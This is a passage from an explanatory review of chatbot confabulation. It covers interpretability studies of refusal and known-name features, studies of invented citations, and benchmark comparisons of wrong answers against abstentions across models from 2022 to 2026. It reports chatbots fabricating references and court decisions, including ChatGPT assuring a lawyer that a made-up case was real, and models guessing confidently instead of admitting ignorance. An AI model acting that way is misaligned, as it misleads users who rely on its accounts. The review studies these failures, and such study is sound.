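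The researchers also edited the chat-tuned model so that no part of it could produce the unknown-name feature, and refusals dropped sharply. This is better evidence about ordinary behaviour than the experiments that added the feature, because those additions were about twice as large as the model's normal activations at that point. The larger Gemma model and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

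Adding the unknown-name feature also made later parts of the network attend less to the name, including the parts that normally retrieve facts about it. The model's statements about its own knowledge reflected these features less well. When asked whether it was sure it knew a name, it favoured "yes" even for unknown names, and adding the known-name feature only slightly strengthened that tendency.

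These experiments suggest that, at least for unfamiliar names, the model has some internal signal that it lacks the answer but fails to act on it. Kang's fine-tuned model may have relied on such a signal when it abstained mainly on questions it could not answer.

### Declining by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in more detail in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chatbot model the company released in October 2024. They built a more interpretable substitute for parts of the network, mapped which of the substitute's features activated or suppressed others, and tested the resulting explanation by intervening in the original model.

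When Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the phrase "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without chat formatting, it continued with "pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a chat, Haiku apologized and said it could find no definitive record of him.

The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, so declining is the default. An unfamiliar name such as Michael Batkin leaves these features active, and features for unknown names strengthen them. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku answers that he plays basketball. When a name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact, recognition of the name can still suppress the refusal, and the model produces a plausible guess.

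The study's example of such a failure was a question about Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. When asked to name one of his papers, Haiku gave the title of a famous deep learning paper that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were active, though less than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study, Haiku declined without any intervention, but it invented an answer when the researchers activated the "known answer" features.

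An author's name may be common enough in the training text to suppress a refusal even if the model has not reliably learned what that author wrote. This could help explain why chatbots invent references, which the singleton bound does not explain. The Karpathy error also resembles the association-driven errors that probes struggle to detect. In such cases, the network may register that the name is familiar without registering that the requested fact is missing.

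The evidence for this account is limited to four chat prompts, and only the one about Karpathy produced an invented answer without an intervention. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from these successes. Activating the unknown-name features unexpectedly did not make Haiku decline the question about Michael Jordan, and interventions had to be large to change its answers. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

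### Choosing between an answer and an abstention

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) covered more models and many more questions. It examined ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from five families, using both answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions had no definitive answer, while others came with a text that lacked the information needed to answer them.

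They measured each model's preference just before it began to write:

margin = score of the most likely token that starts an answer − score of the most likely token that starts an abstention

A positive margin means the model favours answering over abstaining. The margin's sign matched the model's response in 97.6% of cases. The researchers then attached an adjustable gate to each component of the network and trained the gates to find the components that most affected the margin. In the median model, these made up 5.2% of all components. The components that promoted answering generally acted in earlier layers, and those that promoted abstention acted later, often too weakly to reverse the preference for answering.

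To test this, Nguyen and colleagues amplified each group's output by up to three times. The table gives the average error rates.

| Intervention | Answered an unanswerable question | Abstained on an answerable question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Amplify components that promote abstention | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Amplify components that promote answering | 41.8% | 21.0% |

Amplifying the abstention components cut unsupported answers by a third, but needless abstentions rose by almost as many percentage points as unsupported answers fell. If half the questions are answerable, the overall error rate falls only from 30.8% to 30.6%. The models abstained more often without getting better at recognizing when they should.

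A small classifier did improve that judgment. It considered each component's contribution separately, whereas the model adds them together, and decided whether the model should answer. It was right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own preference, and needless abstentions fell to 12.7%. The networks therefore contained information about answerability that they did not fully use when choosing whether to answer or abstain.

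The roles of the components are less clear than their names suggest. Removing the ones that promote answering should have made the models abstain more, but it mostly turned abstentions into answers. The study also leaves out questions whose answers exist but that the model never learned, such as a stranger's birthday. A model could recognize that a question about the future is unanswerable, or that a passage lacks a detail, without being able to identify which facts are missing from its training.

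### How far the evidence reaches ChatGPT

The evidence from models of ChatGPT's time comes mostly from probes, including those of OPT (2022) and Llama 2 (2023). *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* (Duan, Yang and Tam, 2024) also found that the internal activations of LLaMA-family models differed between genuine and fabricated answers. The interventions on refusals all used models from 2024 or later, none made by OpenAI.

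The part of the explanation about name features probably applies to earlier chatbots better than the part about the refusal default. Ferrando and colleagues found the name features in base models, so ordinary pretraining can produce them, and GPT-3.5 may well have had something similar. The refusal default depends on how developers fine-tune a model. Google included examples that encourage refusals when it trained Gemma 2, and Meta documented similar training for Llama 3.1. OpenAI's contractors may have taught ChatGPT to decline much less consistently. In that case, ChatGPT could have registered that a name was unfamiliar and still had only a weak tendency to decline.

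Researchers cannot examine ChatGPT's original network because OpenAI has not released it. But Meta published the parameters of Llama 2 Chat, a chatbot from 2023, so researchers could repeat Ferrando's experiment on that model. They would remove its unknown-name features and count how many refusals turn into invented answers.

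## Observations of released chatbots, from 2022 to 2026

Outsiders could not examine ChatGPT's original network, but they could ask it and the models that replaced it the same questions. Each release was therefore a natural experiment, though a poor one for identifying causes, because developers changed many things at once. GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in both pretraining and fine-tuning, and OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size. Later chatbots could also search the web or write out long reasoning before answering.

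### Invented references

Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for literature reviews of about 2,000 words, each with at least five scholarly sources, on 42 topics such as the original purpose of Stonehenge. They looked for all 636 references in Google Scholar, library catalogues and publishers' websites. They counted a reference as real if they found a work with nearly the same title and authors, even if other details were wrong.

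| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| References given | 222 | 414 |
| Invented, all types | 55% | 18% |
| Invented journal articles | 73% | 18% |
| Invented books | 23% | 8% |
| Invented book chapters | 70% | 70% |
| Real works with at least one wrong detail | 43% | 24% |

About 26% of GPT-3.5's references, and 62% of GPT-4's, were both real and free of substantive errors. Across six earlier studies, 51% of 732 references from ChatGPT were invented. The rates in individual studies ranged from 17% to 94%, although the highest came from only 18 references. How often a chatbot invents references therefore depends heavily on the subject and the prompt.

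In 2023, lawyers for a passenger suing an airline over an injury filed a brief in a New York federal court that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up (*Mata v. Avianca*). One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT said it was. The judge fined the lawyers $5,000. Walters and Wilder note that ChatGPT often answers incorrectly when users ask it to check its own references. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite later legal tests in which leading models invented court decisions with complete confidence.

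Made-up references fit the explanation that models confabulate because of gaps in their training data. A model learns the form of a reference well because it is regular and extremely common, but the details of any one reference are much rarer. The model can therefore produce the right form and fill it with plausible names and title words. All the references that Walters and Wilder collected were in the same citation style, and all were at least broadly relevant to the topic.

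The errors also follow this pattern. Only 2% of the invented articles named a journal that doesn't exist, and a journal's name appears in the references to every article it publishes. When GPT-3.5 cited a real work, it got the title wrong 6% of the time, but 34% of the real articles and chapters it cited had a wrong volume, issue or page number. People mention titles in many contexts, while page numbers rarely appear outside full references. The two models invented books less often than chapters, perhaps because people mention books more, although they cited only 33 chapters. Walters and Wilder did not count mentions in the training data, so this part of the explanation is an inference.

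A model can get a title wrong even if the title appears more than once in its training data. The base models that Kandpal and colleagues tested needed many repetitions to answer reliably, so a model could easily fail to learn a title that appeared on a few dozen pages.

Walters and Wilder argued that if ChatGPT only predicted text, all its references should be wrong. Since some were right, they suggested that the software might try to recognize references and copy them exactly. But prediction alone can explain the correct ones. If a model has seen a title often enough, the exact title is the most probable continuation.

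Rarity explains which references a model gets wrong, but not why it supplies them anyway. The prompt probably contributed here, because it required at least five sources whether or not the model could recall that many. Twelve of GPT-3.5's 42 papers still cited fewer than five works, and only one paper included a warning that its references were samples, not actual sources.

The rate of invention has fallen since then. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports that ChatGPT-5 invented 195 of the 2,736 references (7.1%) it gave in answers about American guidelines for orthopaedic surgeons. Fewer than half of the references were correct in every detail checked. A previous study of ChatGPT-4o mini found that 7.9% of 2,556 references were invented, and the difference between the two rates is small enough to be chance.

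The studies behind the drop from 55% to 7% used different subjects and prompts, and differed in whether the chatbot could browse the web, so the drop doesn't show that ChatGPT became that much better at recalling references or admitting ignorance. A chatbot that finds an article online can copy the reference instead of recalling it. The three chatbots that gave Kalai and colleagues invented dissertation titles in 2025 had not searched the web.

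### Base and fine-tuned models on the same tasks

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) compared 32 models in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. (They are not the team that studied how readers react to expressions of doubt.) Ten models were from OpenAI's GPT family, ranging from the smallest GPT-3 of 2020 to two versions of GPT-4 from 2023. Ten were LLaMA models and twelve were BLOOM models. Nine of the fine-tuned models had a base counterpart with the same pretraining, so those pairs isolate the effect of fine-tuning from other changes between releases.

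The models added numbers of up to 100 digits, solved anagrams, named the largest city within a given distance of another, answered science questions, and edited or reformatted information. The researchers estimated each question's difficulty as the percentage of ordinary people who would fail it. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 had a difficulty of 35, and solving a 16-letter anagram had a difficulty of 97.

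Each question appeared in 15 natural wordings, and the models answered at a temperature of zero, which largely removes random variation. The researchers used automatic rules to label each of the about 4.2 million responses as correct, incorrect or avoidant (not answering the question).

Larger and fine-tuned models gave more correct answers, but fine-tuned models also gave more incorrect ones, because they avoided far fewer questions. In the GPT family, avoidance fell sharply between the smallest GPT-3 and text-davinci-003, a model trained with RLHF. It rose slightly in GPT-3.5-Turbo and almost disappeared in GPT-4. Avoidance also fell in the LLaMA family, but by less.

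A model can give more wrong answers simply because it attempts more questions. To measure how a model fails, Zhou and colleagues left out the correct answers and calculated:

share of failures that are wrong answers = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + avoidant)

Suppose an older model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly, avoids 50 and gets 20 wrong. A newer one answers 60 correctly, avoids 5 and gets 35 wrong. The newer model is twice as accurate, but wrong answers make up 88% of its failures (35 of 40), compared with 29% for the older one (20 of 70). In the study, this share was much higher in the later models.

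With a few exceptions, these models were not cautious enough to avoid more questions as the questions became harder, and avoidance rarely rose faster than errors did. The models also made errors on easy questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-Turbo mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest ones. When people checked the models' answers, they accepted wrong ones as correct too often for any level of difficulty to be safe, except on easy sums and many of the anagrams.

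The BLOOM models are the most useful for identifying a cause. Their developers fine-tuned them on examples of many tasks but did not use RLHF, and Zhou and colleagues still observed the same changes. Fine-tuning on example answers can therefore make a model replace non-answers with wrong answers even without raters who prefer confidence, which fits the behaviour-cloning explanation. RLHF may still have strengthened the effect in OpenAI's models.

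### Was the earlier avoidance caution?

The scoring makes the base models look more cautious than they were. The "avoidant" category includes admissions of ignorance and ethical refusals, but also irrelevant text. A base model asked to add two numbers might write another addition problem instead. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that base models tended to produce outputs that nobody could interpret as an answer. On TruthfulQA, the smallest GPT-3 model similarly earned a high truth score partly by giving irrelevant replies.

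The scoring makes sense for users, because irrelevant text is unlikely to mislead anyone, but it is less useful as evidence about confabulation. Fine-tuning taught the models to treat the prompt as a question, so it would have reduced irrelevant replies and increased wrong answers even if it had no effect on honesty. The results therefore don't show that fine-tuning took away a base model's ability to say "I don't know".

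When the fine-tuned models avoided a question, they more often admitted ignorance and less often produced irrelevant text. This shift was inconsistent, and much too small to make up for the overall fall in avoidance. A comparison that counted only admissions of ignorance would therefore probably be more favourable to the fine-tuned models. They would still have a serious fault, because they answered hard questions almost as readily as easy ones.

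Outside experts raised other limitations in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024). Andreas Kaltenbrunner, who leads a research group on AI and data at the Open University of Catalonia, pointed out that anagrams, additions and geographical puzzles are especially difficult for language models. He also doubted that many people use chatbots for them. Pablo Haya Coll, a computational linguist in Madrid, objected that the paper had taken more than a year to appear, so its models dated from 2023. He expected the conclusions to apply to GPT-4o and Llama 3, but not necessarily to OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering. When he tried the paper's example prompts on an early version of o1, it did much better than GPT-4 had.

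To address newer models, Zhou and colleagues gave dozens of examples in which o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B still made such errors. They described these examples as anecdotal, and neither the examples nor Haya's informal test can show how often o1 failed.

### Stability across wordings

The same experiment measured prompt sensitivity. Counting how often two wordings both succeed or both fail would favour very accurate models, because a model that is right 95% of the time can rarely disagree with itself. Zhou and colleagues corrected for this by calculating:

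stability = ½ × P(correct again | correct) + ½ × P(not correct again | not correct)

The first probability is the chance that a question answered correctly under one wording is also answered correctly under another. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, but which questions it gets right changes at random with each new wording. The probabilities are then about 0.7 and 0.3, so the stability is about 0.5, the minimum. If the model gets the same questions right under every wording, both probabilities are 1, and so is the stability. The researchers rescaled the result to run from 0 to 100.

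Fine-tuned models were generally less sensitive to wording than base models. The improvement was large in the GPT family and modest in the LLaMA family, where even the chat models remained highly sensitive. The LLaMA models and the base versions of GPT-3 were sensitive even on addition, a task with little room for misunderstanding. Some base models could solve easy problems only with carefully chosen prompts. Fine-tuning may therefore have appeared to increase ability partly because it let models use existing skills under more wordings.

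Sensitivity to wording depended surprisingly little on question difficulty. This counts somewhat against the explanation that wording matters mainly when a model's knowledge is weak, since answers to very easy questions should then be highly stable. But people's sense of difficulty is only a rough guide to what a model has learned. A direct test would group questions by how often the model answers each one correctly in repeated attempts.

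Some prompts also worked better than others on hard questions but worse on easy ones. A user who tested prompts on a few difficult examples might therefore choose one that caused more errors in ordinary use.

Later releases continued to become more stable, with exceptions. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) reports a reliability score across variants of the same instruction. Llama 3.3 70B scored 71.0, compared with 57.1 for the earlier Llama 3.1 70B. Both have 70 billion parameters, so size cannot explain the difference. Larger models were also not always more stable, since the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored higher than the 32-billion-parameter version.

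GPT-5 was the most reliable model in that study, but its performance fell by 18.3% when the prompts varied slightly. Not all of this drop reflects prompt sensitivity as defined here, because some of the variants added a constraint or slightly changed what the user wanted. Models usually did worse on those variants than on simple rephrasings. The study tested whether models followed instructions, not whether their factual statements were true.

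### Reasoning models and the decision to answer

A test must record correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately to show whether a new model has learned more facts or just guesses more often. SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in 2024, does this. Each question has a single, short factual answer, so graders have less trouble with replies that mix truth and error.

In 2025, OpenAI reported that o3, one of its reasoning models, made more false claims about people than the earlier o1. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both true and false. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 45 right, while its successor answers 90 and gets 60 right. Accuracy over all 100 questions rises from 45% to 60%, but the number of false answers doubles from 15 to 30, so which model looks better depends on the measure used.

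*AbstentionBench* (2025) combines 20 datasets containing questions that a model should decline to answer, such as maths problems with missing information. Training for reasoning made models more accurate on answerable questions but worse at abstaining. This fits the explanation that rewards encourage guessing, since training on checkable answers often gives no credit for abstaining.

The Llama 3.1 chat models abstained almost equally well on average whether they had 8, 70 or 405 billion parameters. If confabulation came only from missing knowledge, the largest model should have done better, since larger models generally store more facts. But the benchmark's questions have no good answer, so they test whether a model recognizes an impossible question more than whether it recognizes gaps in its own knowledge.

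More accurate models tended to abstain better on maths problems with missing information, but worse on questions about events after their training data ended. Improving a model's general ability therefore cannot be expected to teach it when to decline.

Search tools make results on this last group of questions harder to interpret. An offline model should decline to name the winner of an election held after its training ended, but a chatbot with web access can look up the result. If a newer release abstains less on such questions, it may be guessing more often, or it may have gained access to the answer. Reasoning also makes results on ordinary questions harder to interpret. Calderon and colleagues found that models recalled more stored facts when they reasoned first, so a reasoning model can be more accurate without storing more facts.

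### Errors and abstentions in recent models

The SimpleQA results published by Kalai and colleagues can be separated into the three outcomes. For the four larger models, which they tested in February 2026, the percentage of wrong answers in the table is the accuracy minus the score with a one-point penalty. These are the results without the added safeguard and with no scoring rule in the prompt. Rounding makes these four rows accurate only to within a point or two.

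| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong answers as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 97% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 86% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 48% |

OpenAI released two small models in 2025, o4-mini and then GPT-5-mini, and the second declined to answer far more often. It gave far fewer wrong answers, but better knowledge cannot explain this, because it also gave fewer correct ones. A change in training is the more likely reason, though OpenAI changed much else between the two models.

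Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gave wrong answers about equally often. Gemini answered 71% of the questions correctly and almost never abstained, while Claude answered far fewer correctly but declined to answer a third. Of the questions each model answered, Gemini got about 72% right and Claude about 55%. A model that abstains often can still be less reliable on the questions it answers, because it may have learned fewer of the relevant facts.

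Wrong answers still made up more than 85% of failures in three of the four larger models. Leading models, though more accurate than before, therefore still had the tendency to guess that Zhou and colleagues observed in 2023. The percentages cannot be compared with those in the earlier study, which used different tasks and counted irrelevant text as avoidance.

A comparison of much smaller models distinguishes more clearly between what a model knows and how often it declines to answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) covers Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, which all had an overall accuracy of 30% to 32%. On questions about events after the models' training data ended, Llama declined to answer in 475 of the 487 cases (97.5%) where it failed to give the right answer. Qwen declined in only about a third of its failures, and Gemma fell in between.

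These models lacked the answers for the same reason, but only some of them usually gave replies that acknowledged this. This favours fine-tuning over missing data alone as an explanation, since developers can train models with similar accuracy to respond differently when they lack an answer. The comparison is not controlled, because the three companies also used different pretraining data and model designs. A small Qwen model graded the answers and may have made mistakes.

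Abstention rates can depend on the prompt. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that models abstained more when a question included "Unknown" as an option. The tests covered logic, science and medical questions, and the models included GPT-5.4-nano, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The study attributes the increase more to the structure of the prompt than to the meaning of the added words, so some of these abstentions did not reflect real uncertainty. People rarely offer "Unknown" as a choice when chatting with a model, so a model that abstains readily on such a test may still guess in conversation.
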